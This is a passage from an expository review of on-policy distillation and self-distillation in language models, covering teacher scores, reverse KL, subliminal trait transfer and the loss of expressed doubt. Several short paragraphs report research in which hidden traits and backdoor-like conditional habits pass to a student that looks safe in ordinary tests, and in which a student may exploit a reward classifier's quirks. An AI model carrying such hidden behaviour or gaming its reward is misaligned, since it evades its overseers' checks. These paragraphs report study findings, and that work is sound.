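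Li and colleagues call the missing ingredient "new knowledge". In these experiments, that means whatever changed in the teacher when it practised on mathematics problems, which may mostly be that it chose better strategies and checked them. Their results don't show whether a student would take over new facts as easily.

A developer who has only a dissimilar teacher can first bring the student closer to it. Li and colleagues had the released Qwen3-4B write 200,000 solutions and trained the 1.7-billion-parameter base model on them, then used on-policy distillation on about 30,000 other problems. This student started with a much higher overlap ratio and stayed ahead of one that went straight to on-policy distillation. It had also seen 200,000 more worked solutions, which could explain part of its lead.

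### Restoring a weakened skill

Using a model's earlier version as the teacher can help restore a skill that later training damaged. In the company-documents experiment described under costs, Thinking Machines used this method to raise Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score from 79% to 83%, close to its original 85%.

Training on documents alone lowered the score to 45%. Thinking Machines had first tried to prevent this loss by mixing in chat data. Adding at least 30% preserved most of the skill, but no mixture kept all of it. Training only a small set of LoRA weights didn't prevent the loss either, and the model learned less about the documents.

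Thinking Machines found that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B even on its own writing made it worse at following instructions. It suggests this may happen because each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution by chance, so training on it shifts the model a little. The fixed samples then no longer match what the model would write, so further training on them adds to the drift. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps writing new text and the teacher doesn't change.

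The model also kept its knowledge of the documents, although its teacher, the original Qwen3-8B, knew little about them. By contrast, the student in Li and colleagues' experiment lost nearly everything it had gained. The choice of prompts probably explains the difference. Thinking Machines used general chat prompts, which gave the student little reason to write about company documents. Li and colleagues used mathematics problems, where reinforcement learning had changed the student most. If this is right, the student loses mainly the habits that appear in its rollouts, and a developer can protect other habits by choosing prompts that don't elicit them. Neither experiment varied the prompts to test this.

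Thinking Machines distilled the version of the student that scored 79%. It still followed most instructions, so distillation only had to strengthen an existing skill. The results don't show whether the method would also have restored that skill in the version that scored 45%.

### A teacher that answers in Spanish

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* tested a habit that the student didn't have before training. The student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, learned to answer science questions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher received a correct example solution and an instruction to speak only Spanish. After training, GPT-5 labelled the language of the student's responses.

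| Who wrote the training text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Almost all Spanish | Mostly English |
| Teacher | Almost all Spanish | Almost all Spanish |

The researchers suggest that the teacher, despite its instruction, still predicts English after an English prefix. A student that keeps writing English therefore gets few penalties under reverse KL.

This fits a broader explanation that reverse KL strengthens habits the student already shows and barely introduces new ones, because it pushes less on a token the less likely the student is to write it. When the student writes the training text, it almost never opens in Spanish, so reverse KL hardly raises the probability of Spanish openings. Once a response has begun in English, both models mostly continue in English. Forward KL raises the probability of Spanish openings however rarely the student produces them, and a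 student that starts in Spanish will usually go on in Spanish.

The student also switched to Spanish when trained on teacher-written text with reverse KL, even though the push on rare tokens is just as weak there. This seems to contradict the explanation, but Spanish words aren't rare halfway through a Spanish sentence, where a multilingual model like the student already gives them high probability. Reverse KL can strengthen them at those positions, and because the network uses the same weights everywhere, the change could spread to the beginning of a response. The researchers don't test whether it spreads this way. They conclude only that training on the teacher's text can shift the student towards the teacher's style even with reverse KL.

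Whether a habit is new to the student therefore depends on the prefix. On-policy reverse KL is slow to teach the student to *begin* something it almost never begins, even if the student could easily continue it once begun. Strauss and colleagues saw the same weakness in their tests with newly released software functions. Thinking Machines similarly advises fine-tuning on suitable text to make new tokens possible, then using reverse KL to select among the behaviours the student already has. This is a further reason to start with text written by the teacher, as Li and colleagues and the Qwen team did.

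The Spanish experiment used only one pair of models on one task, and the teacher's habit came from an instruction, which left the teacher able to continue English text. A teacher trained until English became very unlikely would penalise the student's English at nearly every position. Reverse KL would then strongly discourage English, even if it did little to promote Spanish directly.

### How much of the signal concerns style

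A student and teacher that write in the same language can still differ in smaller ways, such as phrasing and formatting. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, measured the size of the scores for different kinds of token. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 mathematics questions, about 11.3 million tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored each token. Fixed rules sorted the tokens into categories such as style, which included connecting phrases, answer labels and formatting, and mathematics, which included numbers, operators, variables and mathematical terms.

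The average absolute token score was 1.226 for style and 0.347 for mathematics, so a style token affected the update about 3.5 times as much as a mathematical one. But there were only about 0.6 million style tokens, compared with 4.7 million mathematical ones, so the total for mathematics was roughly twice as large. Style tokens made up 11% of the two groups combined and received about 31% of the total signal.

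Some of that share is useful. The rules sort tokens by their text, so they can't separate connecting phrases that are decoration from those that start a new approach. The tests with one or two tokens per rollout showed that words such as "But" and "Wait" can change the course of a solution.

Fang and colleagues also compared the student with its own pretrained base, as it was before any instruction or reasoning training. Later training had made words such as "suppose", "maybe", "try" and "strategy" more likely, and had made "calculations", "rewrite", "straightforward" and "verify" less likely. The student had apparently learned to explore and plan more, but not to check more in every respect.

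The teacher's scores often opposed these changes. For each word, Fang and colleagues calculated the share of the total change that had the same sign as the teacher's token score. It was 71% for "idea", 19% for "try" and 14% for "strategy". Ordinary distillation would tend to reverse much of what the student had learned about when to use "try" and "strategy". However, the researchers looked only at tokens the student had sampled, which have negative scores on average, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher reasons differently.

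Their proposed method builds on the student's existing habits. At each token, the size of the update comes from how far the student has moved from its base, and the teacher only decides whether to allow it:

1. The method calculates the student's log-probability minus the base's, then subtracts the average of this difference over the likely tokens at that position.
2. It does the same for the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
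3. If the two results have the same sign, the first one becomes the token's advantage. Otherwise, the token has no effect.

With the models above, the student's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 25.0% to 42.9% with ordinary distillation and to 52.6% with the new method. The teacher scored 62.0%. Across five pairs of models, the new method beat ordinary distillation by 7.8 to 10.4 points, and one 8-billion-parameter student scored higher than its 30-billion-parameter teacher.

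This is good evidence that a student can gain more from developing its own habits than from copying the size of the teacher's preferences. It is weaker evidence that style was the problem, because the ratio between style and mathematics fell only from 3.5 to 3.1. The method also needs a student already trained beyond its base model, because it builds on the difference between the two.

### Reasoning that grows although the teacher is brief

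A student can also acquire a habit that its teacher doesn't have. In *Muted Distillation*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions using a large archive of US Treasury documents or to edit spreadsheets. In each turn, the agent writes private reasoning, then a visible part with a command and sometimes a short comment. The student and teacher were Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters, respectively.

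On the document task, the untrained student wrote about 24,400 tokens per episode and the teacher 19,900. After distillation, the student wrote 36,000. It reasoned for longer in each turn but didn't take more turns.

The researchers classed a reasoning token as padding if the teacher and student nearly agreed on it, with a token score between −0.05 and +0.05. Padding grew from 157 to 271 tokens per turn, while the other tokens stayed near 100. The reasoning therefore became about 44% longer, almost entirely because of added padding.

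Such tokens carry almost no gradient, which explains why training didn't remove them but, as with the repetitive loops in the previous section, not why they multiplied. To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues had the teacher finish reasoning that the student had begun. The more of the student's reasoning the teacher was given, the longer the completed reasoning became. The teacher also gave about twice as much probability to words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". The student may therefore have learned how the teacher continues unfamiliar reasoning, which differs from how the teacher reasons by itself.

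The teacher also penalized what the student did next less when its context included the student's reasoning. Over the first eight visible tokens, the reverse KL was about 0.10 with the reasoning and 0.35 without it. An argument for an action can raise the probability the teacher assigns to it, even if the teacher would have chosen a different action on its own.

Muted Distillation therefore hides the reasoning from the teacher and applies the loss only to the visible part. The student still reasons before it acts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the number of tokens per episode, in thousands.

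| Training | Documents: solved | Tokens | Spreadsheets: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 24.4 | 30.9 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 30.1 | 30.7 | 49.8 | 24.8 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 35.0 | 36.0 | 55.5 | 19.5 |
| Loss on reasoning only | 30.9 | 27.4 | 57.9 | 16.7 |
| Loss on visible part only | 32.0 | 26.8 | 55.5 | 18.3 |
| Muted Distillation | 37.7 | 15.6 | 60.3 | 9.1 |
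| Outcome reward | 42.4 | 13.3 | 57.7 | 35.3 |
| Teacher | 50.9 | 19.9 | 77.3 | 8.6 |

With Muted Distillation, the student used less than half as many tokens as with ordinary distillation and solved slightly more tasks. Hiding the reasoning from the teacher made a large difference. When the teacher could still read the reasoning, applying the loss only to the visible part left the student wordier than before training.

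Scoring the reasoning can't be the whole cause, because on the document task, training on the reasoning alone lengthened episodes to only 27,400 tokens, while ordinary distillation lengthened them to 36,000. Fine-tuning on text from the concise teacher also made the student more verbose, so the problem isn't specific to on-policy training.

The row for outcome rewards gives the clearest available comparison of how the two kinds of training affect such habits. That student trained without a teacher, using a version of GRPO that rewards completed tasks. Its episodes became 45% shorter on the document task and 2.4 times as long on the spreadsheet task. An outcome reward doesn't favour any particular length, so it can strengthen whatever habits happen to accompany success on a given task. These figures cover one student on two tasks, so they don't show whether outcome rewards make reasoning shorter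 or longer in general.

Other teachers can have the opposite effect. For example, a teacher that has seen the answer can train the student to express less doubt, as the next section describes.

### Traits that the text does not show

People can notice Spanish or long-winded reasoning by reading a student's responses. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student can also take over traits from text in which no trace of them is visible, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment:

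1. An instruction such as "You love cats" gives the teacher a preference.
2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any response that refers to the preference.
3. A fresh copy of the original model trains on about 10,000 of these sequences.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the teacher's favourite.

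The student names that animal more often than before, although it has trained only on numbers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

A short calculation shows why a shared base should matter. Suppose the student starts with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights are $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small and includes the trait. For small differences, the KL divergence over any set of prefixes is approximately

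$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta_0+\delta-\theta)^\top F\,(\theta_0+\delta-\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's current weights and the matrix $F$ measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the next-token probabilities after those prefixes. A first gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\eta F\delta$. The overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is $\eta\,\delta^\top F\delta$, which is never negative. Learning to predict numbers like the teacher therefore also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the trait can come with them. If the models have different bases, no small $\delta$ connects them and the argument fails.

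The formula is the same for forward and reverse KL and doesn't depend on where the prefixes came from, so it predicts that hidden traits can also pass through text written by the student. The calculation doesn't guarantee this, because the overlap could come from parts of $\delta$ unrelated to the trait.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that on-policy distillation can pass on a teacher's hidden traits even though the student writes the training text. The teacher and student came from the same base model. After 5,024 samples, every student gave the target animal a higher probability than a matched control did. The median increase ranged from 0.09 to 0.31 across several animals, and peaked at 0.16 to 0.43 by 20,000 to 60,000 samples.

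The students also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Their average log-probability for the correct next token fell by about 0.45, which means the typical probability fell by more than a third. The control students declined by about the same amount, so the trait itself didn't cause the decline.

This result is compatible with the Spanish experiment, where the student and teacher had different sizes and so different starting weights. Switching languages also requires large changes in a few probabilities. A preference for an animal can apparently pass to the student through many small changes, for which reverse KL's weakness on rare tokens matters less.

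A student can take over hidden skills as well as simple preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small random neural network with 420 parameters, a skill that no other model would have by chance. The student acquired some of this skill from unrelated text that the teacher had written. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also take over a related trait. In its experiments with 30 favourite colours, the teacher's preference sometimes increased the student's preference for a similar colour more than for the same colour. A test for only the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss the transfer.

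A student can pick up a hidden trait even from a single score per response. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on lists it had written itself. A judge model gave each list one score, its log-likelihood (the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens), and the student still picked up the judge's hidden trait. This matters for outcome rewards because some developers use a language model to grade responses. A program that only compares the final answer with the correct one has no such trait to pass on.

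### Sampled text and full probabilities

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text it writes. Suppose a trait raises the teacher's probability for one token from 1.0% to 1.2%. The logits show the difference immediately, but detecting it with any confidence by counting how often the teacher writes the token would take roughly 10,000 draws at that position. On-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities, even when it looks up the probability of only one token at each position.

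Mansurov and colleagues compared the two channels directly by training students either on text the teacher had sampled or on its logits. They fine-tuned each teacher on one of two science benchmarks, GPQA or ARC-Challenge, and then trained the students on unrelated material, either number sequences or responses to everyday instructions. The table shows the average accuracy of four students.

| Training material | GPQA | ARC-Challenge |
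|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 72.7 |
| Numbers, sampled text | 29.4 | 75.1 |
| Numbers, logits | 28.2 | 74.7 |
| Everyday responses, sampled text | 31.1 | 75.9 |
| Everyday responses, logits | 31.1 | 75.2 |

Benchmark knowledge passed through both channels, and logits had no advantage. Some of the gains may be unrelated to the benchmarks. For the smallest student, the researchers also used a teacher that hadn't trained on the benchmark. When the sampled text was number sequences, the benchmark-trained teacher's advantage over this one was only 1.5 points on GPQA, or three of the 198 test questions. On ARC-Challenge it was 8.9 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

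That student had 0.6 billion parameters and its teacher 1.7 billion, so they couldn't have started from the same weights. A shared base may therefore be necessary for some hidden traits but not for every kind of knowledge. But models from one family share much of their training, and the student may have learned something simpler than science, such as how to respond to multiple-choice questions.

In these experiments, habits that a teacher shows only under particular conditions passed to the student to a substantial degree only through logits. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* that on-policy distillation can also pass on such habits, even when the student looks safer in ordinary tests.

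## Teachers that have seen the answer and the loss of expressed doubt

On-policy distillation normally requires a second model as the teacher. Self-distillation gives one model both roles. As the student, it answers a problem in the usual way. As the teacher, it scores that answer with extra text in its context, such as a worked solution, an error message or an expert's demonstration. The earlier study of disagreements in computer code used a teacher of this kind. Self-distillation has improved models on science questions, programming and some mathematics tests. It can also train a model to stop expressing doubt, and several models then became less accurate on varied mathematics problems.

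### One model in two roles

Write $z$ for the extra text and $\theta$ for the student's weights. The student writes a rollout $y$ for the prompt $x$ without seeing $z$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\ \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $D$ is one of the divergences described earlier and $\bar\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights. These are usually either a frozen copy of the student from before training or a slowly moving average of its weights during training. The gradient passes only through the student, since otherwise the teacher could reach agreement by ignoring $z$.

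The token score is calculated as before, except that the teacher's prefix also contains $z$. Both roles start with the same weights, so at first the score measures only the effect of $z$. It is positive for tokens that are more likely from a writer who has seen the extra text, and negative for tokens that are less likely.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The model wrote `range(1, n + 1)` and received the feedback "Don't include n." With that comment in its context, the same model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens that set the end of the range and to few others, although it had not seen a corrected program.

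### The case for self-distillation

Three papers proposed the method at about the same time, each using a different kind of extra text. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues use worked solutions to mathematics problems. They argue that explaining a given solution is easier than finding one, so a model that can't solve a problem may still recognise where its attempt departs from a correct solution. The table shows average accuracy on three competitions.

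| Qwen3 student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| 4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| 8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 |

Self-distillation used one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. The saving in tokens is better supported than the gain in accuracy, because self-distillation beat GRPO by less than a point for the two larger students and each score comes from the best checkpoint of a run.

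Outcome rewards give a failed program a zero, even though the error message may show exactly which line failed. Hübotter and colleagues address this weakness with a self-distillation method that puts the error message in the teacher's context. If a task returns only right or wrong, the method uses a successful rollout for the same problem instead. On LiveCodeBench v6, self-distillation raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. Across science questions and tool use, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO scored higher on biology with both models they tested.

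Some of this gain doesn't depend on scoring individual tokens. When the researchers averaged all the scores in a rollout into a single number, the student still outperformed GRPO on programming, though by less than it did with token-level scores.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) aims to teach a model new skills from demonstrations without damaging old ones. Fine-tuning on demonstrations pulls a model towards someone else's writing, whereas a model that has only read a demonstration still writes much as it did before. On a tool-use task, reading the demonstration raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 42% to 100%. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Self-distillation also taught the model facts about natural disasters in 2025, and it then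 answered 98% of indirect questions about them correctly, compared with 80% after fine-tuning.

The teacher has to be good at using what it reads. On chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter student did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 7-billion-parameter student did 4 points better and a 14-billion-parameter student did 7 points better. Hübotter and colleagues likewise found that their method did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

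Shenfeld and colleagues also found that some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely removed the phrases, but the cause lies in the objective. As *iSDFT* (2026) points out, the objective treats the informed teacher as the complete target, when a developer might want the teacher to provide only a direction of improvement. The student therefore learns to write as if it had read material that only the teacher saw.

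### Why such a teacher penalises doubt

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before they recheck a step or try another method. A model with the solution in its context is less likely to do this, so those words tend to get negative scores.

The loss can suppress doubt even when the teacher expresses it in the right places. In an invented example, a student writes a step that is wrong half the time. The student can't distinguish right steps from wrong ones, so it gives "Wait" a probability of 0.30 after both. The teacher has the solution, so it gives "Wait" a probability of 0.60 when the step is wrong and 0.01 when it is right. On average, the two models give "Wait" about the same probability, but it scores +0.69 after a wrong step and −3.40 after a right one, which averages −1.35. Reverse KL therefore lowers the student's probability to about 0.11, the rescaled geometric mean of the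 teacher's two values. Forward KL would leave it near 0.30, their arithmetic mean.

Informed teachers also express less doubt overall. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) took 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved in at most half of its attempts. They varied what the model saw before it wrote a solution and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps".

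| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its private reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Its own rewrite of a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A full solution with its private reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Seeing the answer alone barely reduced the model's expressed doubt. That doubt disappeared when the model also saw a complete worked solution, though much of the drop came from the model writing far less text.

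The disagreement also shows in the probabilities. The KL divergence between the two roles averaged 0.076 over the student's rollouts, but it was up to 6.8 times as high at "Hmm" and up to 3.8 times as high at "wait".

### Falling scores in mathematics

Kim and colleagues then ran Hübotter's method on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with the teacher frozen, and compared it with GRPO. When the teacher saw full solutions, the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. With long reasoning switched on, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 12% of its score and the 1.7-billion-parameter version lost 46%. An Olmo model also scored lower after training than before.

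Expressed doubt fell along with accuracy. GPT-5.4, used as an annotator, counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation. The DeepSeek model's average entropy also fell, from 0.378 to 0.248, so its next-token predictions had become more certain on average, as well as its wording.

One AIME problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows sum to 999 and the columns sum to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that each column's two digits must add up to 9 and that the top row's digits must add up to 8. It then counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000, without applying the condition on the top row. It checked the example given in the problem, but a valid example can't show that a count is too high. The GRPO model kept expressing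 doubt about its steps, applied both conditions and got 45. Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

### When the same training helps

These results seem to contradict the gains that Hübotter and colleagues reported with nearly the same method. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions are of the same six types. LiveCodeBench v6 has 131 problems, used for both training and testing, though testing adds hidden checks. A model trained repeatedly on the same kind of problem can learn to solve it directly, with little need to express doubt.

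To test this, they trained the Qwen3 8B model, with long reasoning switched off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored below GRPO even on the training problems. On unfamiliar problems, the smallest training sets lowered scores the most, and training on the full collection still slightly reduced the model's AIME 2024 score, from 25% to 23%. But on an easier competition, its score rose from 67% to 73%, with responses about half as long. The method helped mainly when the test resembled the training problems or wasn't very hard.

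The amount of reasoning in the extra text also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions using demonstrations without written-out reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, while its responses shortened only from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens. This fits the finding that a model still expresses most of its doubt when the extra text is a solution without reasoning.

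The mathematics gains in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* are harder to explain this way, since its problems were varied and its solutions included reasoning. But its student wrote with Qwen3's long-reasoning mode off, while its teacher scored with that mode on. A model usually expresses more doubt with that mode on, so the setup resembles ordinary distillation from a more reflective model. The starting scores also suggest that the researchers tested the student with long reasoning on. If so, the teacher never directly scored the kind of text the student wrote in the test. When Kim and colleagues repeated this setup with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose at first and later declined. With long reasoning on for both student and teacher, it declined from the start.

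### Whether the doubt does any work

Something else, such as shorter responses, could cause both the drop in expressed doubt and the drop in accuracy. Hübotter and colleagues regard much of the hesitation as filler. In one chemistry example, a GRPO-trained model wrote "Wait" 25 times in 5,549 tokens, remarked that it was going in circles, and chose the wrong answer. The self-distilled model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Some doubt is unnecessary, because GRPO also reduced it in Qwen3 8B while accuracy on new problems stayed roughly stable.

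Kim and colleagues tested the causal link by penalising the ten doubt words during GRPO, even in correct rollouts. Responses grew shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing the words does some harm, but the test doesn't completely isolate doubt, because the list includes words such as "check" and "likely" that have other uses.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by much of the same group, used ordinary fine-tuning to remove expressed doubt. The researchers told each model to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, kept 800 correct solutions, and trained the model on them. Because the solutions were fixed before training, the experiment involved no on-policy distillation or token scores. The table shows accuracy on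 AIME 2024.

| Model | Before | After | Drop in problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | 80.0 | 43.3 | 11 |

The drop for Qwen2.5-7B is only two problems, but the largest model's drop of 11 is much harder to attribute to chance. Fine-tuning on a small set of a model's own solutions doesn't do much harm in itself. In the self-distillation paper, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 800 ordinary solutions lowered its score only from 54.8% to 51.0%, while using 800 correct solutions written with the answer in view lowered it to 20.2%. But the ordinary solutions averaged about 12,000 tokens and the informed ones about 2,000, so the two sets differ in length as well as in expressed doubt.

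Experiments that add doubt give cleaner evidence. The researchers cut off failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models at various points, inserted a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failures then reached the right answer. Resampling from the same point without the remark corrected fewer, and almost none when only the last tenth of the solution remained. The remark didn't identify the mistake, so it must have helped by prompting the model to look again. The test used only failed solutions, though, and the same remark might turn some correct ones wrong.

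Most spontaneous doubt is misplaced. When four reasoning models questioned a step without any visible error, their reasoning so far was wrong in only 24% of cases on average. Such doubt can still be worthwhile on hard problems, because a needless check only uses some extra tokens, while a missed error leads to a wrong answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs* also gives a proof that occasional doubt leads a model towards the right answer, but the proof assumes the point in dispute, that every expression of doubt reduces uncertainty about the answer by a minimum amount.

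Two studies that the paper cites are more sceptical. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that words such as "Wait" correlate only weakly with better performance, and Liu and colleagues found that apparent reflection often turns into repetition. These findings are compatible with the experiments above if rechecking is what helps and the word only makes a recheck more likely. When the researchers blocked doubt words while two DeepSeek models were writing, accuracy fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words instead.

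### Attempts to keep the doubt

The simplest remedy is to show the teacher less of the solution. When Kim and colleagues removed the private reasoning from the solutions, the DeepSeek model lost less accuracy but still finished below its starting point. Qwen3 8B trained this way matched GRPO on the training problems while its AIME 2024 score kept falling, so the training score alone would not have shown the decline.

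Asking the teacher to include uncertainty helped only a little. When the teacher could see a full solution, the instruction raised the number of doubt words in its text from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below the usual 182.5. AIME accuracy after training was slightly better but remained well below its original level. Cutting the learning rate tenfold only delayed the decline.

Freezing the teacher worked better than updating it. As the student becomes more confident, a teacher that follows it also becomes more confident, and the effect compounds. Hübotter and colleagues, however, found a small advantage for slowly updated teachers on programming (49.3% and 50.6% for two versions, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher). They updated the teacher more slowly than Kim and colleagues did, and hesitation may matter less on a small, repeated set of problems.

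Zhao, Xie and colleagues changed the loss instead. Like Fang and colleagues, they found larger disagreements on style tokens than on mathematical ones, so they capped how much any single candidate token could contribute to the loss. Training was stable with the cap, but without it the 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy collapsed within 100 steps. They also used forward KL, which raised that student's AIME 2025 score from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, while reverse KL reached only 37.5%. Both choices should preserve more doubt, since the cap limits the penalty on words such as "Wait" and forward KL averages the teacher's probabilities, as in the invented example. This is untested, because they measured only accuracy.

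*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an outcome reward, applies the teacher's scores only to rollouts with above-average rewards, and phases those scores out towards the end of training. It reports better stability and accuracy than with GRPO or self-distillation alone. Selecting successful rollouts doesn't directly protect expressed doubt, because a teacher that has seen the answer will still penalise hesitation in a correct solution. Phasing out the teacher looks more promising, since the outcome reward can then strengthen whatever checking still helps the student succeed.

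## Combining teacher scores with outcome rewards

The distillation loss doesn't depend on whether the student's answer is correct. As Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out, an imperfect teacher can reinforce plausible tokens in a solution that is wrong as a whole. Once the student matches its teacher exactly, every token score is zero and training stops changing the student, even if both models get the same problems wrong. In the online-shopping comparison described under costs, adding distillation to GRPO left the student at about the teacher's level, below what it reached with GRPO alone.

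Outcome rewards set no such ceiling, but they give every token in a rollout the same feedback, and GRPO gives none when every rollout for a prompt fails. Developers therefore combine outcome rewards with teacher scores, either in one loss or in separate stages of training.

### One loss with two terms

Agarwal and colleagues included a combined objective in their 2023 paper on GKD. For a reward $R$ and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, training maximises

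$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\big[R(y)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\big[\bar D(x,y)\big],$$

where $\bar D$ is the average divergence from the teacher over the response. The reward favours correct answers whether or not the teacher would have written them, and it still has an effect once the two models agree. The distillation term gives feedback on rollouts that all fail, and it makes it harder for the student to exploit a flawed reward by writing strange text. It also takes the place of the usual KL penalty, so it pulls the student towards a better model instead of its own starting version.

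With reverse KL over whole responses, the best possible student gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_T(y \mid x)\,e^{(1-\alpha)R(y)/\alpha}$. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The best student then solves it 80% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 99% of the time at $\alpha = 0.2$. The student can therefore outperform its teacher, but only by raising the probability of correct responses that the teacher could already produce.

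Agarwal and colleagues tested the combination on news summaries. The reward was a classifier's estimate of whether the article supports the summary. A student with 250 million parameters became more factually consistent than its teacher, which was 12 times larger. A larger $\alpha$ made the summaries more similar to human-written ones but reduced the gain in consistency. The same classifier supplied the reward and measured consistency, so some of the gain may come from the student exploiting the classifier's quirks.

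The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which documents a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a version for token scores. By default, it adds a multiple of the outcome advantage to each score:

$$A_t = r_t + w\,A_{\text{outcome}}.$$

This could help with the repetitive loops described earlier, where token scores are close to zero. If a failed rollout has an outcome advantage of −1 and $w$ is 0.1, every token in the loop gets about −0.1, so training discourages the loop. The outcome term would do little to protect a useful "Wait" in a correct solution. If the teacher's score for that word is −3, an outcome advantage of +1 raises it only to −2.9.

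### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

A student can also pass its teacher without any outcome reward during distillation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, introduce a third model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the student before distillation. Adding and subtracting its log-probability shows that minimising reverse KL over whole responses is the same as maximising

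$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This has the form of reinforcement learning. The first term is a reward for responses that the teacher favours more than the reference does, and the second is a penalty for leaving the reference. Ordinary distillation gives them equal weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $\kappa$, and the best student then satisfies

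$$\pi_S(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_T(y \mid x)^{\kappa}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\kappa}.$$

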